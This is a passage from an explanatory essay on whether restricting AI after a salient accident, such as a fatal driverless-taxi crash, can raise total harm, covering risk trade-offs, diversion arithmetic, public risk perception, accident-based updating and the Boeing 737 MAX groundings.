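# When an AI incident could lead to regulation that raises total harm

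## How a safety rule can increase total harm

Governments often restrict a technology after an accident. The restriction usually lowers the risk that the accident exposed, but people who lose access to one technology tend to turn to another. If the replacement is more dangerous, the rule can cause more deaths and injuries than it prevents. Rules on artificial intelligence can have the same effect. Suppose a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian and the city orders all driverless taxis off the road. Most of their passengers will now travel in cars with human drivers. Whether the streets become safer depends on how often those drivers crash compared with the taxis they replace, and on how many passengers stay at home.

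Lawyers and economists have studied the general problem since the early 1980s, mostly for food additives, pollution and car safety. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies on health and the environment. The target risk is the risk that a rule is meant to reduce, which in the taxi example is the risk that a driverless car will hit someone. A countervailing risk is one that the rule creates or increases, such as the risk of extra crashes by human drivers. Total harm is the sum of the target risk and all the countervailing risks, measured in one unit such as deaths or injuries.

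A salient incident is a failure vivid and widely reported enough to change what the public and lawmakers think about a technology. The diversion share is the fraction of a restricted activity that moves to an alternative instead of stopping. If passengers replace eight out of ten driverless rides with rides in ordinary cars, the diversion share is 0.8. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the rule.

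It is easy to misjudge the harm a safety rule causes by overlooking what would have happened without the rule. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment), discusses workers who strip asbestos from buildings or clean up toxic waste sites. Critics of these clean-ups cite the workers' injuries as a risk that offsets the benefits. But these workers would otherwise have had other jobs that also carried some risk of injury, so only the difference in risk between the two jobs counts against the clean-up.

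Adding up all harms in one unit also has a drawback. Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and struggles with the rest, and AI systems cause plenty of harm that is hard to count, such as discrimination in hiring. A total of deaths and injuries is therefore only a partial measure of an AI rule's effects. It is still the right place to start when the argument for the rule is about deaths and injuries, as it usually is after a fatal accident.

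### Four kinds of risk trade-off

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz present these categories in a grid and collect many of the standard examples.

| Name | Kind of harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | Regulators ban cyclamate sweeteners over cancer, and consumers switch to saccharin, which scientists at the time also linked to cancer |
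| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | A water utility cuts chlorine to prevent cancer, and its customers face more waterborne disease |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different people | A policy of recycling lead batteries moves the risk of lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different people | Fuel-economy standards cut air pollution, and smaller cars protect people less well in crashes |

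The fuel-economy case shows that a rule's side effects can be several steps removed from the rule. Daniel Esty, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes these steps in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), his review of the book. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards apply only to new cars and raise their price, so people keep older, less efficient cars for longer. Manufacturers also meet the standards partly by making cars smaller, which puts the people in them at higher risk of injury and death. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and held that the highway safety agency had not adequately considered how a stricter standard would affect road safety.

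The grid also helps to explain why regulators overlook countervailing risks. When the harm changes kind, it often falls to another agency. When it moves to other people, they may have had no voice in making the rule. Esty considers the neglect of these people the most powerful of Graham and Wiener's explanations. With AI, for example, an official in charge of driverless cars will hear much more about driverless crashes than about the crashes of people who would have taken a driverless car if one had been available.

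A rule with a countervailing risk may still be worthwhile, because the side effect may be tiny or worth accepting. Eating more fish exposes people to toxic residues that can cause cancer, but Graham and Wiener's book puts this risk far below the benefit to the heart. By contrast, the book concludes that if drinking water were treated with less chlorine, the added waterborne disease would probably far outweigh any reduction in cancer. Airbags are a well-documented risk transfer. By 1997, according to US government figures that Wiener quotes, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both saved more people than they killed, though the margin was much thinner on the passenger side. Engineers and regulators then improved the trade-off by moving children to the back seat and making airbags that adjust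 how they deploy. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) calls a change like this, which lowers several risks together, a "risk-superior move".

Some risks that a safety rule could plausibly create turn out to be small when someone checks, so a plausible mechanism should not be treated as a finding. In a case that a federal appeals court decided in 1999, industry groups challenged the EPA's new limit on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. They argued that ozone also screens out ultraviolet light, so less of it would mean more cataracts and skin cancer. The EPA replied that the law did not let it consider a pollutant's good effects. Judge Stephen Williams found it "bizarre" that a health statute would limit the agency to half of a substance's effects, and the court sent the matter back. The EPA then reviewed the evidence and concluded that the extra cataracts and skin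 cancers were negligible compared with the benefits of the limit. Randall Lutter, whose research the challengers had relied on, complained with a co-author that the agency had made no effort to update its risk assessments.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often safety rules increase total harm. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk* (1985), wrote that no one knew how common such cases were, and that many if not most safety measures work without any conspicuous shift in risk. Wiener, who has done as much as anyone to publicise the problem, thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, and accepts that some of the claimed trade-offs are exaggerated. Both judgements are impressions, because we can't observe what would have happened without the rules. Even so, rules that raise total harm look like the exception, and a claim that a particular rule does so needs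 numerical evidence.

### The arithmetic of a ban

The numbers required are few. Take one unit of the restricted activity, say a million driverless trips, and suppose a ban removes it. Then

change in harm = d × h_A + (1 − d) × b − h_R

Here d is the diversion share, and h_A and h_R are the harm rates of the alternative and the restricted technology, in injuries per million trips. The benefit people lose when the activity simply stops is b, in the same unit. If the result is positive, the ban has increased total harm.

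For many activities b is close to zero. A cancelled pleasure trip, for example, injures nobody. But b matters when the restricted thing protects people. Sodium nitrite is both a carcinogen and an important protection against botulism, so people who go without it lose that protection even if they replace it with nothing. Similarly, a ban on a medical AI system could have a large b if it left some patients without a diagnosis.

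The harm rate h_R is the sum of everyday harm and the tail. Everyday harm can be measured fairly quickly once a technology is in wide use. The tail is the harm expected from very unlikely, very severe outcomes that may not yet appear in the statistics. It adds p × L to h_R, where p is the probability of the disaster per unit of activity and L is the loss if it happens. For example, if every million trips carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that injures 7,000 people, the tail adds 7 injuries per million trips, even if the event has never happened. For the most capable AI models, most of the disagreement about h_R is about the tail.

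To use invented numbers, suppose driverless cars cause 2 injuries per million trips and human drivers cause 10, that 80% of the banned trips move to human drivers, and that b is zero. The ban removes 2 injuries and adds 0.8 × 10 = 8, so each million banned trips produces 6 more injuries. But suppose the accident that prompted the ban revealed a software fault, and the true rate for driverless cars is 9. The ban then removes 9 injuries and adds 8, so each million banned trips produces 1 fewer. The two cases differ only in what the accident reveals about the injury rate of driverless cars.

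Setting the change in harm to zero gives the break-even diversion share:

d* = (h_R − b) / (h_A − b)

The alternative usually does more harm than stopping, and in that case the ban increases total harm if d is above d*. When b is zero, d* equals h_R / h_A, so a ban on something five times safer than its alternative increases total harm once more than a fifth of the activity moves to the alternative. If b is zero and the alternative is safer, d* is above 1, so the ban cannot increase total harm however much of the activity moves.

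With b set aside, the dispute is about h_R, h_A and d. In the first invented case, changing any one of them can reverse the verdict with the other two unchanged. The ban reduces harm if h_R is above 8, if h_A is below 2.5, or if fewer than 20% of trips divert. People who argue about a post-accident rule often misunderstand each other because one side assumes a different h_R and the other a different d. Asking each side for all three values would save time.

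h_A is harder to learn than h_R. A salient incident draws investigators, journalists and lawyers to the restricted technology, which produces a lot of evidence about h_R. That evidence may come with a lot of fear, since some accidents frighten people out of proportion to their expected toll (psychologists call these dread risks), but it usually contains some information. The alternatives get no comparable scrutiny. Whipple gives the example of the pesticide EDB. Its leading substitutes may have been no safer, and scientists had studied them less. The relevant h_A is also the rate for the people who actually switch, which can differ from the average. If the passengers who give up driverless taxis late on a Saturday night would otherwise drive themselves home drunk, the average driver's rate will understate h_A.

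The diversion share depends on the available alternatives and can change over time. When a country closes its nuclear plants after an accident, for example, the harm depends on whether coal or something cleaner replaces them, which may differ between the first year and the tenth.

Most rules are milder than bans. They require a safer product, which raises the price and drives away only some users. Suppose a new standard halves the driverless injury rate from 2 to 1 per million trips but reduces the number of trips from 100 million to 90 million. Each million trips lost adds 6 injuries, as before, for a total of 60. The remaining trips are safer, which prevents 90 injuries. The rule therefore reduces harm by 30 injuries, and it would still reduce harm if it eliminated any number of trips up to about 14 million. The benefit to everyone who keeps using the product is probably the main reason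 safety standards backfire less often than anecdotes about bans suggest.

A safety rule can also add to total harm without any substitution, either because the protective act is itself dangerous or because the rule makes people careless. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that removing white asbestos from buildings probably does more harm than leaving it alone, because removal stirs up the fibres. The economist Viscusi suggested that parents who trust child-resistant caps may leave all their medicines within reach, including those without such caps. Rascoff and Revesz doubt this "lulling effect" because the caps could just as well remind parents that medicines are poisonous.

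### Deaths from the cost of compliance

A rule can also cause deaths by making people poorer, even if it doesn't push anyone towards a dangerous substitute. Firms recover the cost of the rule through higher prices or lower wages, so households have less to spend on things like medical care, better food or a safer car. If the rule is expensive enough, the deaths from this loss of income could outnumber the deaths it prevents. Economists call this comparison health-health analysis.

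Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, calculates the expenditure that leads to one death by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. The value of a statistical life is the total sum a large group would want in return for accepting a risk that will, on average, kill one of them. Economists infer it mainly from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. A later application to military spending, described in Vanderbilt University's *Post-9/11 wars may have killed twice as many Americans at home* (2019), uses $8.9 million as the value of a statistical life and 10 cents in the dollar as the share for health and safety. If households lose $89 million, they spend $8.9 million less on health and safety. That is the amount they would spend to prevent one expected death, so one more death is expected.

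Estimates of this threshold vary widely. In 1994 Viscusi concluded that rules costing more than $30 million to $70 million per life saved would increase mortality on balance. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, put the figure between $75.4 million and $123.2 million, with a midpoint of $99.3 million. Other economists, working directly from the statistical relationship between income and death rates, have estimated $8 million to $26 million. A rule that costs $1 billion would lead to about 10 deaths at Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint and 38 to 125 on the direct estimates.

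An early attempt to use this argument in politics failed. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of a proposed rule on more than 600 workplace air contaminants, arguing that the cost might make workers poorer and so less healthy. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics." The budget office soon let the rule go forward. Later that year the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that income and mortality were correlated but that nobody had established the direction of causation. It also considered the budget office's method a disguised form of cost-benefit analysis, which the law did not allow for that rule.

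The objection about causation is serious because sick people earn less, so some of the association between poverty and early death runs from health to income. A rule that lowers incomes would have no effect through that channel. Broughel and Viscusi accept that the direct estimates are probably too low for this reason. Their own method avoids the correlation by deriving the threshold from economic theory, so it assumes the causal link and calculates its size. They support the link with a survey of studies in which people's incomes changed by luck or outside events, and the results are mixed. One study found mortality about 2% lower in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened. Among Swedish lottery winners, one team found that a win reduced the probability of dying, while another found better mental health but no effect on adult mortality. When a quirk in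 US Social Security law gave higher pensions to people born before 1917, that group had the higher death rate. Broughel and Viscusi suggest that income may matter more in childhood and take years to affect mortality. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test.

Rascoff and Revesz add two objections that would hold even if it were settled that losing income causes deaths. First, compliance spending is also income for the people who make and install safety equipment, who by the same logic should live longer, and research into compliance may produce useful technology. Second, the number of deaths depends on who pays. A billionaire who pays $6 million to save a life will not die sooner as a result, so a government worried about the effect on poor households could shift the cost instead of weakening the rule. Graham and Wiener leave income effects out of their typology because any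 government spending would have them, whether or not it was for safety.

By Viscusi's division, if people spend a tenth of each extra dollar on health and safety, a rule kills more people than it saves only when each life saved costs more than about ten times the value of a statistical life. That is about ten times the limit in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Broughel and Viscusi applied their threshold to nine recent air pollution rules and found that, on the agency's central estimates, the nine together reduced mortality, although they doubt those estimates. Lawmakers should worry about deaths caused by a rule's cost when they are considering a very costly AI rule with a small expected benefit. In most other cases, users switching to something more dangerous will do much more harm.

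### Counting the side benefits

Rascoff and Revesz's main objection is to risk trade-off analysis as a whole. Rules have unplanned good effects as well as bad ones, but the two argue that analysts look only for the bad ones, which consistently biases the results against regulation. They trace this bias to the field's origins in the deregulatory politics of the Reagan years and of the Republican Congress elected in 1994.

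Rascoff and Revesz's best example of an unplanned benefit is the fall in carbon monoxide deaths. The United States limited car exhaust to reduce air pollution, which by one estimate saved 212 to 551 lives a year. The same limits made exhaust far less lethal in closed spaces. By 1989 an idling new car gave off less than a sixtieth of the carbon monoxide of a 1967 model. Accidental deaths from exhaust fell by half over roughly the same period, although growth in population and car numbers would have been expected to double them. Rascoff and Revesz judge this unplanned benefit considerably larger than the planned one. They also cite an estimate that a modest carbon tax would bring $13 to $14 of benefits from cleaner air for each ton of carbon avoided.

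Side benefits may come to light more slowly than side harms. US drug regulators require prompt reports of harmful side effects but have no comparable requirement for helpful ones. Thalidomide left the market in 1961 after doctors linked it to birth defects, but US regulators did not approve it for a complication of leprosy until 1998. Similarly, an AI standard that requires one company to log its system's failures may later help engineers elsewhere prevent other failures, a benefit that would be missing from the original estimate of the standard's effects.

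Graham and Wiener had considered side benefits, which they called coincident risk reductions, and predicted that they would be rarer than side harms. They argued that organised groups press regulators to reduce the risks those groups face, and that regulators have little reason to care if the risks shift to people who are not represented. They saw no similar pressure to produce unplanned benefits, and expected a regulator who noticed some to either seek support from the people who stood to gain or trim the rule so that they did not get something for nothing. Rascoff and Revesz find this unconvincing. They respond that the argument could apply only to risk transfers and transformations, where the harm moves to other people, and that industry and public-interest groups both take part in most rulemakings. They also find it hard to imagine an official making an effort to stop strangers from benefiting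 by accident. Often this would be impossible anyway, since a limit on sulphur dioxide that also reduces greenhouse gases cannot easily do one without the other.

Wiener replied in 2020 that the 1995 book had already said a full analysis should include what are now called co-benefits, and that the US government's 2003 guidelines for regulatory analysis expressly require agencies to assess "ancillary impacts". The reply is fair on the principle, but it does not support the prediction that side benefits would be rare, and later evidence counts against that prediction, at least for air pollution. In *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020) examined all the major Clean Air Act rules that the EPA issued between 1997 and 2019. Co-benefits were a significant share of the monetised benefits, and in nearly half of the cases they were pivotal to the calculation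 of net benefits.

One objection to letting regulators count any side benefit is that they can then justify nearly any rule, even when a different rule would have delivered the same benefit for much less. A speaker in Regulatory Transparency Project's *Re-Considering Co-Benefits in Environmental Regulation*, a podcast episode, cites the Obama administration's rule on mercury from power plants. The rule had $9.6 billion a year in costs and $4 million to $6 million a year in quantified benefits from less mercury, so the economic case for it rested almost entirely on other benefits.

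The formula should still subtract side benefits. In the first invented case, a side benefit worth more than 6 injuries per million banned trips would turn the ban from harmful to helpful. The mercury objection adds that an expensive rule should not get full credit for a side benefit that a cheaper rule could secure. Similarly, when a ban sends people to a more dangerous substitute, a government may be able to make the substitute safer at modest cost. If it can and does not, the harm from diversion is partly a result of that failure.

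## Why some accidents cause more fear, and when the fear is informative

The effect of a ban depends on how dangerous the restricted technology is, and after an accident most people judge that from the news. Their fear often has little to do with the number of deaths. A bus crash that kills dozens of people may disappear from the news within a week. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, yet it changed how the United States regulated the nuclear industry. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1970s, and they still disagree about how much of the fear is mistaken.

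### Dread and unfamiliarity

The standard method comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, who asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The list ran from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants ranked the items by the risk of dying, gave the safest one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and rated each item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered:

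- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people tend to think they understand new risks poorly. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that account for such correlations, showed that two dimensions accounted for most of them here. One is dread, which combines gut-level fear with the potential for many deaths and the likelihood that a mishap will kill. The other is unfamiliarity, which is higher for risks that are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. People rated nuclear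 power at or near the bad end of almost every scale.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online and found a similar pattern. Their participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as the 1978 group, and the same two factors explained 84% of the variation in the nine ratings. Dread explained 37% of the variation, up from 21% in 1978. Nuclear power had dropped to tenth out of 30 on unfamiliarity but still scored 5.97 out of 7 for its potential to kill many people at once. Both samples are too small for precise comparisons.

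In results from 2013, dread raised the perceived risk of an item, but unfamiliarity lowered it by about as much, because the highest scores went to well-known dangers such as handguns and smoking. The participants who judged risks considered nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles, but they wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer and nuclear power two and a half times safer. Both results count against the simple view that people fear whatever is strange and then want it restricted.

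AI's position on this map probably depends on the kind of AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) starts from the finding that people who feel threatened by one technology tend to worry about others too. It uses Pew Research Center survey data to group American adults by their views of AI's risks and benefits, but it does not use the nine scales, so AI's scores on them have to be inferred. An advanced system that escaped its developers' control would presumably score near the extreme on both factors. A chatbot that gives bad advice would score much lower on dread, since people choose to use it and it harms them one at a time. Driverless taxis are somewhere in between, because they put pedestrians at risk as well as the passengers who chose to ride.

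### What an accident adds

An accident also frightens people because of what it suggests about future accidents. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) calls this the accident's signal value. A train wreck can kill many people without much effect on public opinion of trains, while a small accident in a system that people don't understand may look like a warning of something much worse.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this idea by giving people short descriptions of accidents and asking how much each one revealed about the danger of the activity. Participants thought they would learn little from a bus that skidded off an icy road and killed 27 people, or from two jumbo jets that collided on a runway and killed 600. They thought they would learn a lot from a reactor accident that killed one person inside the plant. Their judgment was sensible, since everyone already knows that buses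 skid on ice. Unfamiliarity therefore probably matters more after an accident than before it.

People also judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can remember examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and others asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. Murders and accidents are in the news more often than strokes, which makes examples of them easier to remember.

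Recent news may have had a similar effect on the 2013 ratings. Private aviation and handguns had moved furthest since 1978 towards "kills large numbers at once". The survey was done a few weeks after an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that these events influenced the answers but can't establish that they did.

Neither mechanism explains why people who know that a risk is tiny may still want to spend a great deal on removing it. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) describe testing this by asking law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The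 risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in a million for others. Half of each group read only that the disease was cancer, while the other half read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

Since one risk was ten times the other, students should have been willing to pay roughly ten times as much to remove it. With the plain description, the Harvard students offered an average of $241 to remove the larger risk and $59 to remove the smaller, about a fourfold difference. With the gruesome description, they offered $250 and $211. The vivid wording barely changed the offer for the larger risk but more than tripled the offer for the smaller one. The groups were tiny, with 13 to 19 students in each group whose size the chapter gives. An earlier run at the University of Chicago had similar results, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser say its sample was too small for firm conclusions.

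A better-known experiment had a similar result. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people in 2001 how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people facing a 99% chance offered 18 times as much as those facing a 1% chance. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists a failed 2018 attempt to reproduce another experiment from the same paper, on attractive outcomes. The replication found a small effect in the opposite direction. It did not test the shocks, but it weakens the evidence for this line of research and is a reason to treat the 2001 figures with some caution.

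People barely distinguish between small probabilities even without strong emotion, and this more general finding has much broader support. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people were willing to pay about the same premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. He thinks people mostly sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe". An accident can move a risk from the safe category, where it may have been for years, to the unsafe one although its probability has hardly changed. People also pay far more to eliminate a small risk entirely than to reduce a larger one by the same amount, which makes a ban more attractive than a rule that cuts most of the harm. However, these studies rely mainly on hypothetical questions. Car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious injury, so people, or at least markets, seem to distinguish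 between small risks better when real money is involved.

Probability neglect can raise total harm even when the government does nothing. In October 2002, while two snipers were shooting people around Washington, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think precautions like this almost certainly increased deaths on balance. Official reassurance may not help much. In some experiments, people became more worried after discussing a very unlikely danger, even when most of the discussion was credible assurances that it was unlikely.

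### Errors made by machines

People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants made forecasts and could bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first study, 361 participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. Some first saw how well the model predicted the results of 15 applicants, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. All then chose whether their pay for forecasting ten more applicants would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

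The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study. But people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had also watched a human and seen the model do better. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both performances saw the model outperform the human. Watching a human make larger errors did not reliably make people less likely to bet on the human.

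Seeing the model's errors made participants' estimates of it more accurate. In the first study, participants who had not seen the model at work guessed that it would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. The participants were also overconfident about themselves. The group that had seen both the model's performance and their own estimated that they would come that close 32% of the time, but the true figure was about 14%. Even so, that group thought the model was slightly better than they were. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with themselves, and in how much weight they gave that comparison when they had to choose between the two.

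After a driverless car kills someone, the public is in much the same position as the participants who saw only the model's errors, because news reports describe the car's failure in detail and rarely mention the crashes that human drivers caused the same day.

Experiments with newer AI systems give a less consistent picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI about 45% of the time. That was significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice, although the analysis used only the easier questions, where people could check the answer by eye. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams, with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. Participants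 then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had been as reliable for participants as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell much less than the value of that chance, which looks more like too little reaction to errors than too much. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have expected worse results than in the demonstration.

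People trusted chatbots even more readily in Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. They accepted an AI's advice 83% of the time, compared with 65% for another person's. Participants lost trust in a chatbot that was always wrong when they learned the right answer after each conversation. It persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 48% without this feedback.

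These results differ partly because only some of the experiments let people see the machine's errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice may never find out that it was wrong. A widely reported failure may therefore be the first feedback many users get, and a fall in trust could correct earlier overconfidence.

People also set a higher safety standard for driverless cars than for human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, sometimes for ordinary cars and sometimes for self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be accepted at the same rate. One plausible reason is that most drivers think they are better than average, so a car that matches the average driver seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Such a standard can increase total harm. Driverless cars that were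 twice as safe as human drivers would fall well short of it, but banning them would add injuries if more than half of the lost trips moved to human drivers.

### What dread can get right

Sunstein's critics, including Slovic and the law professor Dan Kahan, think he treats too much public fear as error. They argue in part that dread can contain information missing from the usual statistics.

Slovic and his colleagues found evidence of this for nuclear power. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the lay groups estimated that it caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. When the researchers asked how many times worse a disastrous year would be, the lay groups gave nuclear power by far the largest multiplier. In the ban formula's terms, they were worried about p × L, the expected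 harm from a rare disaster. Their estimate of p or L may have been much too high, but a safe record in ordinary years would not have shown that.

The critics also argue that people's feelings about a risk express their views about how society should be organised. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review by Kahan, Slovic and two co-authors of a later book by Sunstein, makes this argument and reports survey evidence that such views predict which risks people fear. Dread also reflects things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether the victims agreed to take the risk and whether they shared in the benefits. A pedestrian killed by a driverless taxi had no say in the trial, and someone can consider that death worse than the death of a reckless driver without being mistaken about the number of deaths.

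Sunstein accepts part of this, and points out that fear is itself a harm because it is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful or dangerous precautions. If a rule calms people at a reasonable cost, that counts in its favour. But this is a better argument for spending money on reassurance than for a rule that causes extra deaths.

The calculation can include people's values by giving some injuries more weight than others. In the previous section's first set of invented numbers, a ban prevented 2 injuries and added 8 for every million driverless trips. For the ban to reduce weighted harm, a supporter would have to consider an injury from a driverless car more than four times as bad as one from ordinary driving. Some people may hold that view. Others would probably reject that weighting once they saw it, which would mean their support for the ban came from a mistaken belief about the risk.

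### How far one accident should move an estimate

Signal value can be calculated if the starting estimate comes with a measure of how much experience supports it. Suppose that the estimated rate of some event, such as a fatal crash, is r per mile, and that this estimate rests on experience equivalent to M miles. The technology then covers m more miles, and k events occur. The new estimate is

new rate = (r × M + k) / (M + m)

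The formula adds the new events to the ones already implied by the old estimate and divides by the total distance. This is called a gamma-Poisson model, and it assumes that events occur independently and at a steady underlying rate.

One accident changes an estimated accident rate more when the estimate rests on less driving. For example, the estimate might be 1 accident per 100 million miles before one accident occurs in 10 million new miles. If the estimate rests on the equivalent of 300 million miles, it counts as 3 earlier accidents, and the new estimate is 4 accidents in 310 million miles, or about 1.3 per 100 million. If it rests on the equivalent of only 10 million miles, it counts as a tenth of an accident, and the new estimate is 1.1 accidents in 20 million miles, or 5.5 per 100 million.

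This difference can reverse the case for a ban. Suppose the alternative causes 3 events per 100 million miles and nothing else is lost when a trip doesn't happen. If the banned technology's rate is 1.3, a ban raises total harm if more than about 43% of its miles move to the alternative. If the rate is 5.5, a ban lowers total harm even if all of them do. Strong reactions to accidents are therefore often justified for new technologies but usually not for mature ones.

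If the newer technology covers another 90 million miles without an event, its estimated rate falls back to 1 per 100 million. A complete ban prevents those miles, so the estimate stays at 5.5 unless investigators learn something from the accident itself.

Investigators often learn what caused an accident, and the cause may matter more than the number of accidents. A software fault that every car in the fleet shares is much stronger evidence about the next million trips than a pedestrian running out from behind a parked van, though engineers may be able to remove the fault overnight. The updated risk estimate also depends on counting all the miles driven since the starting estimate, not just those in the city or month where the accident happened.

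M is the hardest number to choose, because software changes often and experience with an old version counts only partly towards a new one. If a company replaces its AI model every few months, M may be small even for a product that millions of people have used for years.

### Too little reaction: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

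The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond if the plane's controls pushed the nose down by themselves. In December its staff estimated that leaving the software unchanged could lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about one every three years. They assumed a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft flying over roughly 45 years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same software forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and European regulators the day after. The United States followed on 13 March and did not let the planes carry passengers again until late 2020.

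The FAA's plan was defensible if its estimate was right. Only about 300 of the planes were in service between the two crashes, so the estimate implied roughly a 1% chance of another crash in those 19 weeks. The agency may have been very unlucky, but it is much more likely that the estimate was too low. It depended on how well pilots would cope. The Ethiopian crew had the November order and switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, but they still could not regain control.

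The choice of M helps explain how a regulator could underreact. Suppose the MAX had made 300,000 flights by the time of the first crash, and the starting estimate was 1 fatal crash per 10 million flights. If the record of the older 737s counts in full, with M at say 200 million flights, one crash barely changes the estimate. If M is only 500,000 flights, because the older planes did not have the new software, the estimate rises about thirteenfold. By the time of the grounding, the MAX had crashed twice in roughly 500,000 flights, a rate many times that of its predecessors.

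The Lion Air crash caused too little fear, partly because much of the public saw it as one more airline accident in a distant country. Early discussion in the United States focused on the airline's maintenance and its pilots. The case for grounding the planes held even if the FAA's own estimate of the danger was correct, because most passengers who lost a seat on a MAX would have flown on a safer airliner without the faulty software. A grounding in November 2018 would have cost the airlines and Boeing a lot of money, but it would have been very unlikely to increase the number of deaths.

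## How an accident becomes a new rule

US regulators did not ground the 737 MAX after its first crash, but they grounded it within three days of the second. Most accidents are like the first crash and change the rules little. An accident is more likely to produce a law when the news covers it heavily, the public is frightened, officials expect to be blamed if they do nothing, and somebody already has a proposal ready. A law is also more likely if an organised group stands to gain from the restriction. Nobody involved has to estimate how dangerous the alternative is or how many people will switch to it, so the process does little to prevent rules that raise total harm.

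### How alarm spreads

A frightening claim can become more believable just because more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call this an availability cascade and describe it as a mixture of two processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger rely on what others seem to believe. Suppose two families tell their neighbours that a buried waste dump has made their children ill. A third family's children are healthy, but the parents assume the other two families know something and start to worry aloud. A fourth family now hears from three worried households, though only two of them had any evidence. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet to avoid disapproval, so newcomers hear few doubts. Both processes make examples of the danger easier to remember, and people tend to judge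 a danger as more likely when examples come to mind easily, which is known as the availability heuristic.

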